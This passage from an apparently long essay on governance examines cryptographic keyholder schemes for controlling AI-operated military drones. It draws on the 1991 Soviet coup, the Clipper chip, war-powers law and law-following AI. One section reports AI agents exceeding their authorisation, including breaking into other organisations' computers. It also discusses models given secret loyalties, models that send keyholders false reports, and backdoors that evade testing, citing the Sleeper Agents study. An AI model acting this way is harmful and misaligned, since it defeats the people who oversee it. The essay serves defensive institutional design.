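Boldyrev had the most direct knowledge, but his behaviour fits poorly with his testimony. After learning that the president's terminal was offline, he asked someone to look into it and went home, which would be surprising if he believed the country had just lost control of its nuclear forces. Sagdeyev was a well-informed outsider speaking by telephone from Washington in the week of the coup. Stepankov's conclusion has some support from Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry. Tsypkin reports that Maslyukov said the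 General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization.

The Moscow Times distinguishes between two kinds of codes, which resolves part of the disagreement. Authorizing codes carry the political order to attack, while enabling codes physically allow the missiles to fire. The briefcases handled only authorization. One briefcase may therefore have been enough to send a valid order but not to launch a missile, while the General Staff, which controlled the enabling codes, may have been able to launch without one. This seems the most likely explanation, but the system was secret and Boldyrev's statement still counts against it. If this is right, the coalition sufficient to launch was inside the General Staff.

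Military officers seem to have prevented the plotters from taking control. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases, and the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block the plotters' orders. Moiseyev later claimed that he had changed the codes himself. In September Gorbachev, who had been cut off from the system for three days during the coup, told the American senator Sam Nunn that central control had "absolutely" never been in doubt. Nunn was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021).

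Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and by 2004 the Russian president's bodyguards and communications belonged to a service that answered only to the president. A scheme with several keyholders has to go further and give each keyholding institution its own guards and its own link to the drones. Otherwise whoever runs the shared network can isolate all of them at once.

### Replaced, threatened or deceived keyholders

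The Soviet plotters also tried to make their takeover look lawful by announcing that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice president, Gennady Yanaev, had taken over. Under the succession rules, as Tsypkin describes them, the military would have activated a backup briefcase for Yanaev if Gorbachev had died or lost office. There is no evidence that it did, but a rule meant to keep the country defended could have given the plotters a working briefcase without their having to steal one.

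The law on AI forces should therefore say who may declare a keyholder unfit, and exclude anyone who would gain the key as a result. An acting keyholder should not be authorized to approve armed deployment at home until the institution has voted to confirm the appointment.

Legal changes to an institution can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose the governing party passes a law that adds eight judges to the invented state's court, and the head of government appoints them all. He had already appointed four, so he has now chosen 12 of the 20, and the chance that his appointees form a majority on a panel drawn by lot rises from 24 to about 66 per cent. Every step was legal, and the court still holds its key. One defence is to bar new judges from these panels until after the next election. The reviewer should ask which coalitions could lawfully form within a year or two, as well as which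 exist today.

Threatening the signers is faster, and a drone can't distinguish a willing signature from one given at gunpoint. The head of government would have to coerce or persuade seven committee members and two judges to force a domestic deployment. These nine people are much easier to reach if they are all in one building, so they should sign from different places. The drones should also wait several hours after the last signature before they unlock for use at home, and every member of the committee and the court should be notified of the request immediately. Since any one institution can stop a mandate, colleagues who are still free would then have time to act. The wait would also delay a lawful deployment against a fast-moving rebellion.

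Keyholders who have been deceived can still approve an order freely, with genuine signatures. When Boldyrev's staff asked why the president's line had failed, they were told there had been a rock slide near Foros. He recognised this as false because he had already heard about the coup on the radio. A committee that gets all its information from the defence ministry has no such independent source, and adding keyholders who read the same reports helps little, as the threshold arithmetic showed.

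The search for sufficient coalitions will not identify a ministry that writes all the evidence, because the keyholders could still refuse. The reviewer needs a separate list of anyone who could obtain approval by misleading all the keyholders at once.

### When the AI itself is the bypass

All these checks assume that the drones follow approved orders. An approval gate restrains a system only if the system complies with it or physically can't bypass it.

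Davidson and colleagues warn that someone with access to an AI's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves that person's interests while appearing to obey the law. The people who trained the model may then be a sufficient coalition for some acts, even though they hold no key. In the invented fleet, the separate processor would still keep the weapons locked unless there was a valid mandate. But a disloyal model could choose harmful targets within a mandate or give the keyholders false reports. It could also hold its fire while its patron's troops entered the capital, because a mandate allows a drone to shoot but does not force it to.

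Testing may miss such a loyalty. If it affects the model's behaviour in only one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. These were experiments on text and code, and nobody is known to have hidden a loyalty in a military system, but the results give reviewers good reason not to rely on a model's clean test record.

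The state can make a hidden loyalty harder to introduce by requiring several people from different organisations to approve and record each stage of training. It could also buy models from two developers and have each model control half the drones, so that one corrupted model could not control them all. Buying two models costs more, and the safeguard fails if both developers started from the same base model or used the same AI to help build theirs.

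An AI can also exceed its authority without being loyal to a plotter. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI can do harm without being hostile, because extra resources or freedom of action may help it complete its task. In 2026, AI agents at leading companies went beyond what their operators had authorized, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. A military AI with orders to hold two bridges might treat the edge of its permitted area as an obstacle. It should therefore have no access to the keyholders' devices, the register of keys or the software that checks signatures.

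The reviewer should add the AI to the list of parties and ask what it could bring about without anyone's consent. If the same model flies the drones, summarises the intelligence and writes the software updates, it takes part in nearly every route, and those roles should count as one party. For drones based at home, the state could also store the ammunition separately, in depots whose guards answer to neither the ministry nor the head of government. Loading it by hand would take hours and require many people, who could refuse.

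## Judging whether keys reproduce a constitutional division of authority

A constitution relies on several safeguards that a key does not supply, including guards who refuse to load ammunition. A drafter who claims that three keys amount to a separation of powers should therefore test that claim against each function of a constitutional division. Such a division gives some bodies a veto, assigns different decisions to different bodies, requires officials to give public reasons, makes them answer to different electorates and serve different terms, allows decisions to be corrected afterwards, and relies on many people to carry out orders.

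### Six functions

The veto is the constitutional power that a key reproduces best. An officer can violate a statute that requires the court's consent and attack anyway, but a drone that needs the court's signature keeps its weapons locked without it. This veto covers only the 6,000 drones, however, whereas a legislature that refuses to pay for a campaign can also stop tanks, ships and soldiers.

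Keys can also assign different decisions to different bodies. For example, they could imitate the American rule that Congress may not fund an army for more than two years at a time. Each drone's chip would stop working two years after its last renewal, and only a new law could renew it. The legislature would decide whether the fleet keeps operating, but not where it flies. This would be harsher than the original rule, since soldiers stayed at their posts when Congress failed to pass funding bills for 43 days in autumn 2025, whereas drones with expired chips would have stopped. The legislature should therefore have to vote a year before the chips expire, to leave time to resolve disagreements.

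Public reasons are harder to supply. A signature means yes, but a missing signature could mean no, not yet or a broken device. The law can require each keyholder to attach a written reason, and a drone can reject a mandate without one, but fixed code can't check whether the reason is honest or just a stock phrase. Unlike legislators who debate a war in public, keyholders who approve secret missions don't have to answer opponents who know the subject, unless someone publishes their reasons later. Publishing them after 90 days would protect most missions and still let voters see what the keyholders had accepted.

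Election law gives officials different electorates and terms. American voters replace the whole House every two years but only about a third of the Senate, so one election can't change every seat. The invented state could stagger its committee elections in the same way. If three of the nine seats came up every two years, a party that began with none could hold at most six after two elections. It could not reach the seven votes required for armed deployment at home until the third election, four years after the first. Keys can help enforce term limits by expiring on the day the holder's term ends, so that an official who refuses to leave office still loses the ability to sign.

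A key can't undo an attack, but it can help people correct a mistake by leaving proof of who approved what. After the night in Seoul, two generals gave different accounts of an order one had passed to the other by phone. A signed mandate would have recorded the order, its time and its source. That proof is useful only if a court can try the signers or voters can remove them, and those remedies come from the ordinary constitution.

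Keys do worst at replacing the many people who carry out orders. The head of government needs only nine other people's approval to send the drones into the capital. In the earlier calculation, 300 crew members who each had a 1 in 100 chance of refusing would all obey about 5 per cent of the time. For nine signers to give the same protection, each would need about a 28 per cent chance of refusing, or more if the head of government could go to another member or judge instead. Senior judges may well refuse that often if asked to help attack the legislature. But with so few signers, the protection depends on who they are and what they stand to lose.

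### Means and motives

In *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that the members of each branch should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others. He also argued that they should not depend on another branch for their pay, because if they did, their independence in everything else "would be merely nominal". But he relied most on giving officials the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and the interests of the person should be connected with the rights of the office. For example, a president vetoes a bill that weakens the presidency partly because it would reduce his own power.

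A key allows its holder to withhold a signature, but the motive to do so has to come from the holder's position, and that motive differs among the three institutions. Committee members have a strong motive to protect the legislature, because a leader who closes it ends their careers, but they also have a motive to help their party. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that the branches of the American government check each other mainly when different parties control them. If that is right, the committee's five members from the governing party will often approve what their leader wants, while the four from the opposition may refuse good requests in order to embarrass him.

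The leader's allies do have one selfish reason to hesitate. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a leader who has seized power with AI could then replace even loyal supporters with machines. A committee member who signs away the legislature's authority may get nothing lasting in return.

Judges have no voters to please, and Madison accepted that permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. Their motive is mostly professional, because they want their judgments obeyed and a military government may not obey them. A commissioner whose only job is to hold a key would have less to defend. With no court, party or constituency, the commissioner might find signing the easiest way to keep the job. A drafter should therefore prefer to give keys to institutions that would lose other powers in a coup.

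Secrecy weakens every keyholder's motive to refuse a bad mission. If the court refuses a mission and a town falls, people will blame the court, but if it approves a bad mission, it shares the blame with two other institutions. A judge who prevents a disaster by refusing gets no credit, because nobody learns of the disaster that was avoided. Publishing refusals after a delay, along with the reasons for approvals, would make the distribution of credit and blame a little fairer.

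A leader who already commands an AI force has little reason to support keys, which would mean sharing control of it. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful people should want strong protections while they don't know who will end up in charge. The easiest time to pass a law requiring keys is therefore before the force exists and well before an election whose winner seems certain.

### Two heads of government

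So far everyone has agreed on who holds each office. Suppose instead that the invented state's legislature votes 61 to 59 to dismiss the head of government, and then elects his rival. The original head of government replies that two of the 61 were under suspension that morning, so the vote was tied and he is still in office. Lawyers can defend either position, and both claimants start giving orders.

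The old head of government still has the signing device, and the drones still have his public key on their list. Their processors can check a signature but receive no information about the vote. His five party colleagues on the committee approve missions abroad, and the court keeps signing because the country is at war. He therefore goes on directing the fleet, while his rival can't move any of the drones. He lacks the seven votes to use the drones at home, but he may not need to. Possession of the device has in effect settled the dispute, because commanders, civil servants and foreign governments will tend to deal with whoever can give orders that are carried out.

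The rule against easy changes of keyholder makes this worse. If issuing a new key requires every approval that the most serious action requires, the current keyholder must also approve it, so he can veto his own replacement indefinitely.

When two people claim the same office, soldiers can at least weigh their claims. President Yahya Jammeh of Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. When neighbouring states massed troops to remove him, the head of his army, who had earlier pledged loyalty to him, said his soldiers would not fight them, and Jammeh left within days.

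But soldiers may also back the loser or split between the two sides. After Ivory Coast's election in 2010, the electoral commission announced that Alassane Ouattara had won. The Constitutional Council, headed by an ally of President Laurent Gbagbo, then cancelled enough northern votes to declare Gbagbo the winner. Both men took the oath of office on the same day. Many army units stayed with Gbagbo for months, and about 3,000 people died before forces loyal to Ouattara captured him in April 2011.

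During that crisis, foreign officials did something close to reassigning a key. Ivory Coast shares a central bank with seven other countries, and in December 2010 the member countries' ministers decided that only Ouattara's representatives could sign for the Ivorian government's accounts. The bank's governor, a Gbagbo ally, kept letting Gbagbo draw money and had to resign in January. The ministers had transferred the legal authority in a day, but they needed about a month to get the bank to comply. Gbagbo then took over the bank's local offices.

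The invented state could give its court the power to reassign a disputed key, but Ivory Coast's Constitutional Council shows the danger of doing so. A panel of three judges should not have this power, because two friendly judges could choose the head of government. The full court of 12 could decide instead, with at least eight votes required. The incumbent appointed four of the judges, who could neither keep him in office by themselves nor block the other eight. The drones should accept the court's order from any base's computer, because otherwise a defence ministry that supports the loser could block the order by not loading it.

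While the judges deliberate, the drones should accept neither claimant's signature. Unlike an army, a locked fleet can reject both without splitting into armed camps. Missile defence would continue under its standing mandate, and for up to two weeks the committee and the court could renew existing missions abroad without changing them. Nobody could start a new mission or use the drones at home. If the court awards a claimant the key, the new holder should not be able to authorize use at home until the legislature confirms them. Otherwise the committee and the court could install a puppet to supply the third signature.

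An enemy might attack during this two-week freeze. A party could also invent a dispute to ground the fleet, so the freeze should begin only when at least seven judges find that both claims are serious.

### Binding before the act

Despite these difficulties, keys have an advantage over most constitutional remedies because they take effect before the act. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, relies on reports and deadlines instead. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw them within 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress has authorized the operation.

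Presidents have sent Congress well over 100 reports. Only one, President Ford's on the seizure of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock, and the fighting was over by then. Under the law, the clock also starts when a president should have sent such a report but didn't, but nobody has been able to make a president accept that it has started.

In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo. The House tied 213 to 213 on authorizing the air war and voted against ordering a withdrawal. The Clinton administration argued that Congress had consented by funding the campaign, and the courts dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress. In 2011 the House refused to authorize the air campaign in Libya and, on the same day, refused to restrict its funding. The Obama administration continued the campaign past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline,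 arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because Libyan forces could hardly endanger Americans.

That argument matters a great deal for AI-operated forces because they put few of their own side's people at risk. The Trump administration took it further in November 2025, when it told Congress that its attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not reach American personnel. Under that reading, a president could fight a long war with AI-operated drones without starting the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. A drafter should define hostilities by the force a state uses, regardless of whose people are in danger.

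Congress has also found it hard to end an operation. The Resolution allowed the two houses to order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but *Chadha* almost certainly made that provision unenforceable. When Congress instead passed resolutions that needed his signature, on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, President Trump vetoed both, and the Senate failed to override him by the required two-thirds majority. The Resolution has still had some effect. Presidents usually report to Congress, and many operations have ended within 60 days, though often for other reasons.

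The War Powers Resolution differs from a key mainly in what happens when legislators do nothing. The Resolution says that an unauthorized operation must end, but in Kosovo and Libya a divided House let the operations continue. If the drones had needed a signature from Congress, the same division would have kept them on the ground. A 24-hour mandate expires by the drone's clock, regardless of how anyone defines hostilities.

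This strength doesn't extend to crewed aircraft, which a president could send instead. Legislators who have to sign before a war may also sign too readily because they fear being blamed for a defeat. And some fighting could start under permissions the keyholders gave long before. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, "war"* that automated self-defence could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine, for example when autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles from two countries react to each other. The standing mandate for missile defence carries a small risk of this, even though it allows fire only at objects in flight.

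### Dividing authority with cryptography

Governments and researchers have tried to divide state power with cryptography, though to control surveillance rather than armies. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decode them during a lawful wiretap. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, split into two parts. The Department of Justice (1994) announced that NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce, would hold one part and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division would hold the other. One part alone was no help in finding the key, so the division was mathematically sound.

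The political division was much weaker, because both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal investigators who would ask for the keys. An agency that wanted a key had to send both agents a written request certifying that its wiretap was lawful, and a lawyer on the investigation had to vouch for this. The announcement did not require the agents to judge whether the wiretap was justified. They confirmed that the request was in order, much as a missile crew checks a launch code. A judge normally had to authorize the wiretap, but no judge held part of the key, so two obedient agents could have released it without a judge's approval.

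All the chips also shared a "family key", which let investigators read a chip's serial number. According to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994), the Department of Justice held one part of the key and the FBI, an agency within the department, held the other. NIST also admitted that investigators using the prototype decoder had to end the access by hand when the wiretap expired. The time limit therefore depended on the people it was supposed to restrain, although NIST said later versions would end the access automatically.

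Officials knew that the choice of agents was a problem, and by June 1994 a working group was looking for alternatives outside the Cabinet departments. Later proposals gave the spare keys to a "trusted third party", though according to EPIC's *Key Escrow*, the government would have approved that party. The public never accepted the idea. When the government adopted the standard, a NIST official conceded that "the vast majority of comments were negative", and law professor Michael Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* calls the campaign for the Clipper chip unsuccessful. People had other reasons to dislike the chip, including its secret algorithm, so its failure doesn't show that better-chosen agents would have won them over.

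The computer scientists Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum later designed a scheme that gives each agency more to judge. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014) begins with an FBI investigation of bank robberies. The FBI obtained records of phones that had been near three of the banks, covering about 150,000 users, and found the one phone that had been near all three. This caught a robber, but it also gave the FBI data on nearly 150,000 innocent people.

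The protocol encrypts each phone number in several layers, one for each agency that must take part. The layers include random values, so the same number looks different every time it appears. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a temporary one without random values. Once all the agencies have done this, identical numbers look identical, and the agencies can find the phones that appear in every set without reading any of the numbers. They then decrypt only the matches. If there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant.

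*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) cut the time needed for 150,000 entries from 116 minutes to 10.5 and extended the method to tracing a suspect's contacts. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps from one suspect can reach 27,000 people, so the warrant has to state how many steps the agencies may take. That limit serves much the same purpose as the limits on area and force in a mandate.

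The feature most worth copying lets an agency see how broad a search turned out to be before it allows anyone to use the result. Keyholders of an AI force could do the same. After the drones counted the possible targets in an area, the committee and the court would see the number and could cancel the mission before the weapons unlocked. If they had expected 20 tanks and the drones reported 400, something would be wrong with the mandate or the sensors.

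Segal and colleagues also argue that an investigation may keep suspects' names secret, but that public law must set out its procedure so that citizens can read and challenge it. An AI force could publish its approval rules, the limits on its mandates and the number of refusals without revealing any mission. This would give the public some of the reasoning that a signature does not provide.

None of this makes the agencies independent. The calculations work the same way whether the agencies are a police force, a court and a legislature's auditor or three offices in one ministry. Segal and colleagues say that accountable surveillance needs an established rule of law and a democratic process. Their scheme can make it harder for one agency to abuse its power in a state that already has both, but it can't create either.

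### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A state could try to build the power to refuse into the AI instead of adding keyholders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break any law when doing so served their superior and was worth the risk.

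O'Keefe and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that runs a prison and tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He can't sue the AI, because it isn't a legal person, and in this example the state is immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties on the AI and require its makers to design it to obey those duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as their central innovation, since the AI would have duties without the full rights of a person. But the threat of prison can't deter a drone, so an AI force's obedience to the law would depend almost entirely on its design.

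Designing models to follow the law covers decisions that keyholders never see. Such a model could refuse to fire on a surrendering tank crew, even if the mandate allowed an attack on the tank. Programmers would not have to translate every law into code, because current AI systems, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability.

Ambiguous law is a serious difficulty because a model that relies on its own reading might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which would leave the final say with human judges. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, and that the model would have to ignore improper ways of winning a case, such as bribing a judge, when it predicts the ruling.

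No court has yet ruled on the disputed 61 to 59 vote, and the result depends on whether two suspensions were valid. Soldiers would disagree and argue about this, but 6,000 copies of one model would probably reach the same answer. If the model decided which claimant to obey, its reading of a doubtful point of parliamentary procedure could determine who governs the country.

Some official also has to tell the model what the law is. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the drones must be built to follow these interpretations, a president can make an order lawful by declaring it lawful. Building them to do otherwise may infringe the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every government AI with one ruling, and suggest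 that a panel of judges randomly drawn from around the country should hear such disputes first.

The people who train the model have even more influence, because they decide what it does when an order conflicts with the law. A head of government who controlled the training could have the model treat his own lawyers' opinions as law. It would then pass many tests of legal knowledge and still help him seize power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, consider it essential to verify that an AI will obey the law, even when someone instructs it not to, before it receives government power. Test results alone are weak evidence of that, as the experiments on hidden behaviour showed.

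O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a chip that runs only AI systems that a public or private body has certified as law-following. That body would hold a key to the whole fleet, so the drafter would have to ask who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members. Much of this is still a research programme. More than forty scholars worked on it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to state a consensus.

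For the invented fleet, the safest combination would let the model refuse an order that all three institutions had signed, but never let it use force without their signatures. If the model misread the law, it could then cancel a mission but not start one. People could still die, because if one copy refuses to cover advancing infantry, every other copy may refuse too. The state would need some human-crewed forces to take over, and those crews could also refuse an unlawful order.
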